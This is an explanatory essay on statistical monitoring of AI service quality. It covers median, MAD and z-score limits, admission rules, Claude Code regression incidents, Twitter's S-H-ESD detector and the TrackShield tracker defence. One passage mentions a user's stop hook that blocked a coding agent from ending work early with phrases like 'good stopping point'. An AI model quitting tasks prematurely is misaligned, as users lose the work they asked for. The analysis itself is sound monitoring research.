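Whether a monitor detects a fault depends on how much its readings normally vary. With 10,000 graded answers a day, chance moves the daily mean by about 0.01, and the smaller fault lowers it by 2.4 times that amount. But users and tasks also change from day to day, and grading more answers doesn't remove this variation. Suppose it shifts all scores up or down together, with a standard deviation of 0.1. A limit of three standard deviations then allows the mean and the median to fall by 0.3. When 16% of answers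 fail, the mean detects the fault but the median misses it. At 0.8%, both miss it, and so does the 5th percentile, which falls by only 0.08. The failure rate barely detects it, because a healthy day with all scores 0.3 lower than usual would put 1.39% of answers below −2.5, compared with 1.42% on a day with the fault.

The example exaggerates the damage, because many misrouted requests probably still received a usable answer. If only a quarter of them failed, the worst hour would have had 4% bad answers and the median would have fallen by 0.05.

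All of this would hold even with a perfectly clean baseline, because the z-score rule, Tukey fences and the MAD rule would all be applied to a reading that has barely moved. Using the median to summarise a day's answers is also very different from using it to find the centre of a baseline, because extreme values are a nuisance in a baseline but may be the fault the operator is looking for in a day's answers.

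### A small drop across many tasks

The instruction about answer length went to every Claude Code user on the affected models, so the fault may have been small but widespread. A small drop is hard to measure even with a good evaluation.

Suppose a coding agent normally solves 60% of test tasks, and its true success rate falls to 57%. With fifty tasks a day, the measured daily rate has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 50), or 6.9 percentage points. This 3-point drop is less than half of that. The drop would equal three standard errors only after 2,400 tasks, or 48 days, but the instruction was in use for four days.

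Feedbagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro* describes a daily test of Claude Code on software tasks, started in response to the 2025 incident. Outsiders can detect a large regression quickly with such a test, but they need weeks of results to detect a drop of a few percentage points.

Ablation needs fewer tasks because it runs the same ones with and without the suspect line. Suppose that out of 1,000 tasks, the agent solves 60 only without the line and 30 only with it. The other 910 have the same result both times and add no noise. The drop is again 3 points, but the standard error is only 0.94 points, less than a third of the drop. Two separate sets of 1,000 tasks would give a standard error of 2.2 points and leave the result in doubt.

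### Monitoring each slice of traffic

Dilution gets worse when an operator pools traffic from different models and platforms. If a fault affects 16% of the answers on a platform that carries 5% of the traffic, only 0.8% of all answers are bad. In the example above, the mean for that platform falls by 0.48 and the overall mean by 0.02.

Smaller slices also have noisier readings. If a slice has a share w of the traffic, its sampling error is 1/√w times that of the overall mean. A fault confined to that slice shifts the slice's mean 1/w times as much as the overall mean, so the ratio of shift to sampling error is 1/√w times higher in the slice, or about 4.5 times higher for a slice of 5%. A fault that affects all slices equally shifts every mean by the same amount, so the ratio is lower in the slice by the same factor. An operator therefore needs both slice and overall readings.

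More slices also produce more false alarms. With thirty slices, raising k from 3 to 3.9 brings the number of false alarms back down to that of a single reading at k = 3. When a fault is confined to one slice, the higher threshold reduces sensitivity by much less than slicing increases it.

Comparing slices can also remove variation that affects all of them. In the worst hour of the 2025 incident, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers, while the share on Bedrock never exceeded 0.18%. A widening gap in quality between the two services would have been suspicious even on a day when tasks were unusually hard everywhere. The usual gap may not be zero, because the services may have different customers, so the operator should compare each day's gap with the usual one.

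However, the way the data is sliced must match the fault. For the routing bug, comparing server types would have been most useful, since the misrouted requests all went to one type. Sticky routing also concentrated the bad answers among some users, so counting users with several failures in a row might have revealed more than counting failed requests.

For the caching bug, the relevant slice was sessions resumed after an hour's break. The repeated deletions also made requests miss the cache, where the servers keep text they have already processed. Anthropic believes this explains complaints about usage limits running out too fast. A healthy session of twenty turns after a break should miss the cache once and then mostly hit it, so a miss on every turn would have been obvious in a chart of resumed sessions. But an operator has to think of that slice in advance, and there are many possible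 slices.

### One developer's logs from early 2026

The most detailed public data on the second incident come from a user. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) credits Stella Laurenzo with publishing on GitHub an analysis of 6,852 Claude Code session files. The logs belong to another developer, who posted the full text of the analysis as *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026). Claude wrote the analysis, which covers 234,760 tool calls between 30 January and 1 April.

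| Reading | 30 Jan – 12 Feb | 13 Feb – 7 Mar | 8 – 23 Mar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files read per file edited | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

The agent evidently began reading less code before editing it. InfoQ writes that the symptoms align closely with Anthropic's three causes. The dates, however, fit poorly. The number of files read per edit had already fallen to 2.8 in the week of 16 February, more than two weeks before the effort setting changed, and the instruction about answer length came two weeks after the logs end. In a Hacker News reply, Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team mentioned an earlier change, made on 9 February, that let Opus 4.6 decide by default how long to think.

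The analysis blames a setting that hid Claude's reasoning from users in early March. Cherny replied that the setting changed only the display. The analysis's own estimates support that claim, because the median length of a block of reasoning was about 560 characters just before the change and 600 after it. The fall from about 2,200 characters had come earlier, in February.

The developer's work also changed. The developer ran one to three sessions at a time in February, and five to ten or more in March, across ten projects. API requests rose from 1,498 to 119,341. The percentages in the table imply about 1,160 edits in the first period and nearly 15,000 in the third. Different projects may need different amounts of reading, so the logs can't show how much of the decline came from the model.

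An operator could apply all three rules to the weekly figures. From the week of 26 January, the numbers of files read per edit were:

21.8, 6.3, 5.2, 2.8, 3.2, 2.5, 2.2, 1.7, 2.0, 1.6

When all ten weeks form the baseline, the first week's reading inflates the standard deviation to 6.1 and puts the lower z-score limit at −13.4, which no decline could cross. Most of the ten readings are low, so Tukey fences flag only 21.8 and the MAD rule flags only 21.8 and 6.3, both from the earliest weeks.

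Using the first three weeks as a fixed baseline gives a more useful result. On a log scale, which suits a ratio, the MAD rule has a lower limit of 2.7 and flags every week from 2 March onwards. The z-score rule has a lower limit of 0.87 and flags none, because the reading of 21.8 inflates the standard deviation. This is only an illustration, since three readings are far too few for a reliable limit and the first covers just three days.

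The daily counts from a script called a stop hook show masking more clearly. The script blocked the agent from stopping when its last message contained phrases such as "good stopping point". For the developer's main group of projects, the analysis lists these counts:

| Date in March | 8 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 18 | 19 | 21 | 22 | 23 | 24 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
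| Blocked stops | 8 | 10 | 8 | 2 | 14 | 43 | 10 | 28 | 10 | 14 | 25 | 4 |

It reports none before 8 March. If all other days count as zero and each day is compared with the previous thirty, the z-score rule flags 8, 14, 15, 17 and 18 March and no later days. The count of 43 on 18 March increases the baseline's spread so much that three days later the limit is 28.6, just above that day's count of 28. The Tukey fences flag ten of the twelve days. The MAD rule flags all twelve, but only because its MAD is zero, as often happens with counts that are mostly zero.

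All three rules would have raised their first alarm on 8 March, so masking would have ended the z-score alarm early but not delayed its start. The zeros before that date are also doubtful, because the developer added each phrase to the script after a specific incident, and earlier sessions may have run with no script to count the phrases.

### What Anthropic changed

After the first incident, McAllister said that Anthropic would introduce evaluations that better distinguish working systems from broken ones, and run them continuously on the systems that serve users. The company also promised better tools for investigating user feedback without weakening privacy. It replaced the approximate token selection with an exact method, despite a small loss of efficiency, and added a test for unexpected characters before new software goes live. Dilution doesn't affect that test, because Thai characters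 in an English answer are suspicious however good the other answers are.

Continuous evaluations of the servers might not have caught the 2026 faults, which were in Claude Code's settings, its handling of long sessions and its instructions. After that incident, Anthropic said that more of its staff would use the exact version of Claude Code that customers have. It also said it would run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to the system prompt, continue to test the effect of individual lines, and give its code-review tool more of the related code. Changes that might reduce intelligence would get a longer trial period and a gradual rollout.

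None of these measures changes how a monitor calculates its alarm limits, but a gradual rollout can avoid the need for a historical baseline. If a random tenth of users receives a change first, the operator can compare them with the rest on the same day. Past anomalies then can't widen the limits, and a day of unusually hard tasks affects both groups alike. Dilution remains a problem. The caching bug affected only sessions resumed after an hour's break, so an average over all sessions in the test group could still have looked normal.

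## Two detectors built on the median

Two published detectors use the median and the MAD to monitor running software. Twitter used the first in the 2010s to monitor its traffic and servers. The second, TrackShield, appeared in October 2026 and monitors a program that tracks objects in video. Neither monitors a language model, but both combine the median with other features that an AI operator may need, such as a correction for the time of day and a rule about which readings may enter the baseline.

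### Removing the daily cycle

Suppose a service's traffic follows a smooth daily wave between 2,000 and 6,000 requests a minute, with random scatter that has a standard deviation of 100. One night a fault doubles the traffic from 2,000 to 4,000. The reading is 20 standard deviations too high for that hour, but it equals the overall mean, so no rule that ignores the time of day can flag it. The upper limits are about 8,250 for the z-score rule, 9,660 for Tukey fences and 10,300 for the MAD rule. The MAD rule has the highest limit because most readings on a wave are near its peaks and troughs, far from the median.

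If the operator first applies seasonal adjustment, subtracting the usual traffic for that time of day, the z-score and MAD limits are both only about 300 requests above the expected level.

Hochenbaum, Vallis and Kejariwal (2017), in *Automatic Anomaly Detection in the Cloud Via Statistical Learning*, describe two versions of Twitter's detector, S-ESD and S-H-ESD. Both begin with a standard method called STL, which splits a series into a seasonal part, a trend and a residual:

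1. It estimates the trend with a moving average and subtracts it.
2. It groups the remaining values by their place in the cycle, for example all those from 9 a.m., and smooths each group over time. The result is the seasonal part.
3. It re-estimates the trend without the seasonal part and repeats the process until the results settle.
4. Optionally, it repeats everything with less weight on readings that fit badly. A reading gets no weight if its residual is more than six times the median size of the residuals.

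For normally distributed residuals, the limit in the fourth step is about four standard deviations. The median helps keep anomalies out of the seasonal estimate before outlier testing begins.

Seasonal adjustment needs a lot of data. Twitter used at least two weeks of data so that each series contained two weekly cycles. According to *Anomaly Detection on Seasonal Metrics via Robust Time Series Decomposition* (2020), a paper from eBay, STL needs at least seven cycles. For a weekly cycle with one reading a minute, that is 70,560 readings.

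### Why Twitter subtracted a median

Subtracting the trend as well, before testing what is left, can create anomalies that never happened. When a server runs hot for several hours, the smoothed trend rises during those hours and also just before and after them. Subtracting it pushes the normal readings before and after below their usual level, so the detector flags a dip. Hochenbaum and colleagues found such false dips in Twitter's server metrics. They therefore kept STL's seasonal part but replaced its trend with the median of the whole series, which a few hot hours hardly change.

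A single median suits only a fairly flat series. Vallis, Hochenbaum and Kejariwal, in *A Novel Technique for Long-Term Anomaly Detection in the Cloud*, report that growth in Twitter's metrics often became noticeable after more than two weeks. They split longer series into two-week windows and gave each window its own median. Windows that cut a weekend in two produced many more false alarms.

This method took 4.23 minutes on three months of minute-by-minute readings. Using STL's own trend took 13.48 minutes, and a fitted curve based on quantiles took 13.62. The Twitter teams that ran the services reported that the two slower methods also raised many false alarms.

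### Mean and standard deviation against median and MAD

S-ESD applies the generalized ESD procedure to the adjusted readings. This procedure repeatedly removes the most extreme reading and recalculates the mean and standard deviation. S-H-ESD (the H stands for "hybrid") uses the median and the MAD instead at every step. Both versions use the same seasonal adjustment and the median in place of the trend, so comparing them isolates the effect of replacing the mean and standard deviation.

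Hochenbaum and colleagues illustrate the difference with a server metric that was abnormal for much of the time. Its standard deviation was 3.08 and its MAD 1.52. S-ESD flagged 1.11% of the readings and S-H-ESD flagged 29.68%. (The paper puts the gap between the mean of 6.59 and the median of 5.45 at about 1.2%, but it is 21%.)

The generalized ESD procedure can find a large group of anomalies if they all lie far from the rest. Here the anomalies probably ranged from mild to extreme. If so, after each removal the next reading was only slightly less extreme, and the other remaining anomalies still inflated the standard deviation.

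The main comparison covered six server metrics, read hourly, and ten business metrics such as tweets per minute. Precision is the share of flagged readings that were true anomalies, and recall is the share of true anomalies that the detector flagged. The percentages in the column headings are significance levels.

| Data and definition of an anomaly | S-ESD at 5%: precision / recall | S-H-ESD at 5% | S-H-ESD at 0.1% |
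|---|---|---|---|
| Server metrics, above a capacity limit | 96% / 35% | 75% / 85% | 80% / 80% |
| Business metrics, above a capacity limit | 54% / 60% | 43% / 69% | 52% / 62% |
| Server metrics, far from the usual level for the time | 100% / 34% | 90% / 84% | 94% / 77% |
| Business metrics, far from the usual level for the time | 100% / 29% | 100% / 46% | 100% / 32% |
| Artificial anomalies in smoothed data | 100% / 96% | 100% / 97% | 100% / 95% |

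Hochenbaum and colleagues combine precision and recall into one score, the F-measure, and report gains of 17.5% and 29.5% for S-H-ESD under the first two definitions. These gains are in percentage points; under the second definition, the score rose from 0.415 to 0.71.

The figures need some care because nobody had labelled the production data independently. The teams that ran the services chose a threshold, and every reading above it counted as a true anomaly. In these tests, both versions looked only for high readings and removed the highest one at each step, so they flagged readings in the same order and differed only in where they stopped. S-H-ESD stopped later, which raises recall and tends to lower precision whether or not there was masking.

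Comparing the versions at different significance levels helps to separate the two explanations. On the business metrics, S-H-ESD at 0.1% performed almost exactly like S-ESD at 5%, so using the median and the MAD had little effect there beyond that of a looser threshold. On the server metrics, S-H-ESD at 0.1% still found more than twice as many anomalies as S-ESD at 5%. This pattern fits masking, since Hochenbaum and colleagues say that anomalies typically make up less than 1% of readings in application metrics but up to 5% in server metrics, and one server metric had about 30%.

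The artificial anomalies are little help in choosing between the two versions, because both found every one that was at least three standard deviations high. For the mildest, at 0.75 standard deviations, recall was 72% for S-ESD and 79% for S-H-ESD.

### Objections and computing cost

Ryan, Parnell and Mahoney (2019), in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection for Advanced Manufacturing*, object that the critical values in the ESD procedure assume a mean and a standard deviation. Scores based on the median and the MAD can have heavier tails, which would cause extra false alarms. On normally distributed residuals, this matters mainly for short series. Over two weeks, the MAD is typically off by about 6% with hourly readings and by less than 1% with readings every minute. Heavy-tailed residuals are a bigger problem, however long the series is.

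Ryan and colleagues also tested S-H-ESD, Twitter's detector, on the temperature of an industrial machine, where it found none of four known anomalies. Their own method, which uses the mean and the standard deviation, found one, but only about one in 250 of its flags was correct. The settings for S-H-ESD probably hurt its results, because they capped its flags at 0.04% of the readings, less than one in each window of 961.

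Hochenbaum and colleagues say that S-H-ESD is slower than S-ESD because it has to sort the readings to find a median, and they recommend S-ESD for long series with few anomalies. They give no running times for either version. S-H-ESD is still fast on a single series, taking 0.17 seconds for one window of Twitter's sample data in a test by Ryan and colleagues.

Twitter ran S-H-ESD once a day on the last 14 days of each metric and sent an email if the previous day contained an anomaly. Each day was therefore tested against a baseline that included it. If a metric made a very large, lasting jump, the emails would have stopped about a week later, when the new level filled half the window.

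R-bloggers (2015) reported the detector's release as a free software package. Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software, lists the package as archived, with its last change in August 2019. The method is still available in other software, such as the database TDengine, whose documentation page *Statistical Algorithms* lists S-H-ESD as a built-in detector.

### How TrackShield scores a video frame

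An object tracker, for example in a self-driving car, receives a box around each object that another program has detected in a video frame. It matches these boxes with the objects it is already following, called tracks. Matching takes longer when there are more boxes and tracks. In *TrackShield*, Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026) designed a monitor to keep matching fast when someone floods the tracker with phantom objects.

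TrackShield logs six readings per frame. Four of them are suspicious when they rise: the number of tracks, its change since the last frame, the number of unmatched boxes, and the number of tracks multiplied by the number of boxes. The other two are the shares of tracks and boxes that found a match, which are suspicious when they fall. Each reading x gets a score

z = (x − m) / s

where m is an exponentially weighted moving average of past readings. The spread s comes from the last 120 readings that the monitor accepted into its baseline:

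s = the larger of MAD + 0.05 × |median| and φ

The median and the MAD thus set only the spread. The centre is a kind of mean, and each accepted reading moves it 2% of the way towards that reading.

The other terms are scale floors, for when the MAD is zero or close to it. The absolute floor φ is 1 for counts and 0.02 for shares. The relative floor is 5% of the median, so it grows with traffic. If a tracker has followed exactly 20 objects for some time, the MAD is zero and s is 1. With 100 objects, s is 5, so one extra object scores only 0.2. TrackShield adds the relative term to the MAD, so this term also widens the limits when the MAD is well above zero. Twitter's released code has no such floor. It stops searching when the MAD reaches zero and flags nothing further.

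TrackShield then adds up the scores that point in the suspicious direction, counting the share of matched boxes at half weight. It treats a frame as anomalous if the total exceeds 6. A single full-weight reading has to be 6 spreads off to reach that threshold alone, but if all six readings are off, about 1.1 spreads each is enough.

Under the admission rule, a frame may update the baseline only if its total is 6 or less and the tracker has not hit a hard limit on how many tracks and boxes it may compare. Gu and colleagues set this limit from the 99th percentile of normal video, and it does not depend on the scores.

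TrackShield's response depends on how long the anomaly lasts. A single anomalous frame counts as an emerging anomaly, and TrackShield then allows at most 15 new tracks per frame. If at least three of the last five frames were anomalous, the anomaly counts as sustained, and TrackShield also deletes doubtful tracks. If 5% of normal frames exceeded the threshold by chance, independently of one another, at least three out of five would exceed it only 0.12% of the time. Neighbouring frames resemble each other, though, so the true figure would be higher.

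### What the tests measured

Gu and colleagues ran the tracker on a small onboard computer, using one street scene from a standard video collection. The table shows how the tracker performed with different parts of TrackShield switched on.

| Condition | Average number of tracks | Tracking time per frame | Frames over 50 ms in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal video, no defence | 20.5 | 3.3 ms | 0% |
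| Attack, no defence | 1,677.7 | 139.9 ms | 100% |
| Attack, score-based responses only | 365.0 | 44.2 ms | 100% |
| Attack, hard limit only | 489.7 | 12.6 ms | 79.6% |
| Attack, full TrackShield | 1.8 | 6.3 ms | 0.7% |

Across six scenes, the full system cut tracking time under attack by a factor of 23 to 27. On normal video, it added about one millisecond per frame and lowered a standard accuracy score from 57.6 to 56.5. During an attack, the tracker remained fast but missed almost all real objects, including 12,047 of 12,075 in a separate accuracy test with a threshold of 10.

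These tests compare the responses. Gu and colleagues did not replace the MAD with a standard deviation, remove the floors or switch off the admission rule, so the results don't show how much each contributed. The experiments also barely tested the MAD's resistance to masking. The first baseline came from trusted normal video, and in the full system the hard limit took effect on every attacked frame, so the admission rule kept all of those frames out of the baseline. With no anomalies in the baseline, a standard deviation would not have suffered from masking either.

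### One series with and without an admission rule

A short series shows what the admission rule adds. Take an agent whose tool calls failed at these rates, per thousand calls, on nine ordinary days:

10, 12, 9, 11, 13, 10, 8, 12, 11

The median is 11 and the scaled MAD is 1.48, so a MAD rule with a threshold of 3 has limits of 6.6 and 15.4. A fault then raises the failure rate to about 40 for eight days. One monitor always uses the previous nine days as its baseline, while the other uses the last nine readings it did not flag.

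| Day | Failures per 1,000 calls | Upper limit, all readings admitted | Upper limit, flagged readings refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 15.4 | 15.4 |
| 2 | 42 | 15.4 | 15.4 |
| 3 | 39 | 19.9 | 15.4 |
| 4 | 41 | 20.9 | 15.4 |
| 5 | 40 | 35.2 | 15.4 |
| 6 | 38 | 52.3 | 15.4 |
| 7 | 41 | 47.9 | 15.4 |
| 8 | 40 | 44.4 | 15.4 |

The first monitor stops raising alarms on day 6. When an engineer repairs the fault and the rate returns to about 11, this monitor flags the first five healthy days. The monitor with the admission rule flags all eight bad days and none of the healthy ones.

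This success does not depend on the median, because a z-score rule computed from the nine ordinary days also has an upper limit of 15.4 and flags the same eight days when it uses the same admission rule.

The median matters when an anomaly has already entered the baseline. Suppose the oldest of the nine readings was 40 instead of 10 because of an earlier fault. The mean is then 14.0 and the z-score limit is 43.6. A z-score monitor does not flag the new readings of about 40, so the admission rule adds them all to the baseline. The MAD rule still has an upper limit of 15.4, so it flags the new readings and keeps them out. An operator who cannot be sure that the first baseline is clean has good reason to use both the MAD rule and the admission rule.

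The median also limits a side effect of excluding flagged readings from the baseline. False alarms remove the most extreme healthy readings, which shrinks the measured spread, tightens the limits and causes more false alarms. In long runs of normally distributed data, a z-score rule with a threshold of 2 ends up with limits at about 1.45 true standard deviations, so it flags 15% of healthy readings instead of 4.6%. The MAD rule's limits settle at about 1.85 standard deviations, and it flags 6%. At a threshold of 3, the effect is negligible for both rules.

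An admission rule does not protect against slow drift, because each reading is inside the limits when it arrives.

### When the change is legitimate

Suppose the rise to 40 is harmless. The operator has added a search tool that reports "no results" as an error, so the failure rate will stay at 40. The monitor without an admission rule raises alarms for five days and then treats 40 as normal. The monitor with the rule excludes every new reading, so its limit stays at 15.4 and the alarm continues until somebody resets it.

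*ViBe*, a paper on separating moving objects from the background in video, describes the same deadlock. If a program learns the background only from pixels it already classifies as background, it can never learn the patch of road uncovered when a parked car drives away, and may classify that patch as a moving object indefinitely. A program that learns from every pixel avoids this problem but gradually absorbs slow-moving objects into the background. ViBe does not learn from suspicious pixels, but it copies values from neighbouring background pixels, so it eventually learns the uncovered patch. An operator with many servers could similarly borrow readings from servers that are not raising an alarm, if they run the same software.

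TrackShield's settings don't limit how long it can keep frames out of the baseline. Gu and colleagues did not test a lasting legitimate change, such as a car turning from an empty road into a crowded one, but one of their tests on normal video came close to a deadlock. When they lowered the threshold from 6 to 4, TrackShield intervened on 99.8% of normal frames and the accuracy score fell to 17.4. The hard limit also took effect on every frame, so under the admission rule no frame could update the baseline.

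TrackShield's response to the alarm probably prolonged it. During a sustained anomaly, TrackShield deletes every new track as soon as it appears, so new objects remain unmatched, and unmatched boxes raise the anomaly score. When Gu and colleagues stopped deleting tracks in their first frame and relaxed one of the deletion criteria, the accuracy score at the same threshold recovered to 57.0.

### Ways to end the deadlock

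The simplest remedy is to limit how long baseline updates can be skipped. Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tested such a limit on recordings from industrial plants in *Where Does Detection Fail?*. Their monitor recalculated its baseline every hour from a 12-hour window. A guard skipped the update if more than 20% of the previous hour's readings were unusually high, but it could skip at most 24 updates in a row. The baseline used means and covariances, calculated after pulling in the most extreme 1% of values at each end, so the test shows how an admission rule performs without a median absolute deviation (MAD).

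The table gives results for five detectors on a water-treatment recording that includes a ten-hour attack. Each figure is the probability that a randomly chosen reading from an attack scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Detector | Fixed baseline | Hourly updates | Hourly updates with guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDN | 0.814 | 0.771 | 0.802 |
| FuSAGNet | 0.848 | 0.709 | 0.920 |
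| TranAD | 0.428 | 0.391 | 0.391 |
| NSIBF | 0.836 | 0.823 | 0.834 |
| GeCo | 0.887 | 0.518 | 0.518 |

An admission rule can keep out only anomalies that produce high readings. The guard helped FuSAGNet a great deal but made no difference for TranAD and GeCo, presumably because too few of their readings were high enough to trigger it.

Across three plants and all five detectors, guarded updates were hardly better on average than never updating (0.759 against 0.751). The average rose to 0.809 when Shi and colleagues updated only those baselines that no longer fitted. They took the median deviation in each hour and then the median of those hourly values, which a short attack barely affects, and counted a baseline as no longer fitting if the result was more than ten times the expected level. This check used the whole recording, so an operator could not apply it live in the same form. It also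 cannot distinguish a harmless change from a fault that lasts for most of the recording.

To make that distinction, the monitor needs information from outside the readings. *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* (2026) tests a monitor that has to pay for correct labels and buys more of them when the inputs look unusual. After a harmless change in the inputs, this monitor kept buying almost every label. A second version reset its baseline for normal inputs once the labels gave enough evidence that the error risk was still acceptable. It eventually bought fewer than 1% of the labels, and in the tested cases it raised the same alarms as the first version after harmful changes.

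The agent's operator could do this by hand. Reading a few dozen of the failed calls on the first day would show that most were searches without results, and the operator could then start a new baseline at 40.
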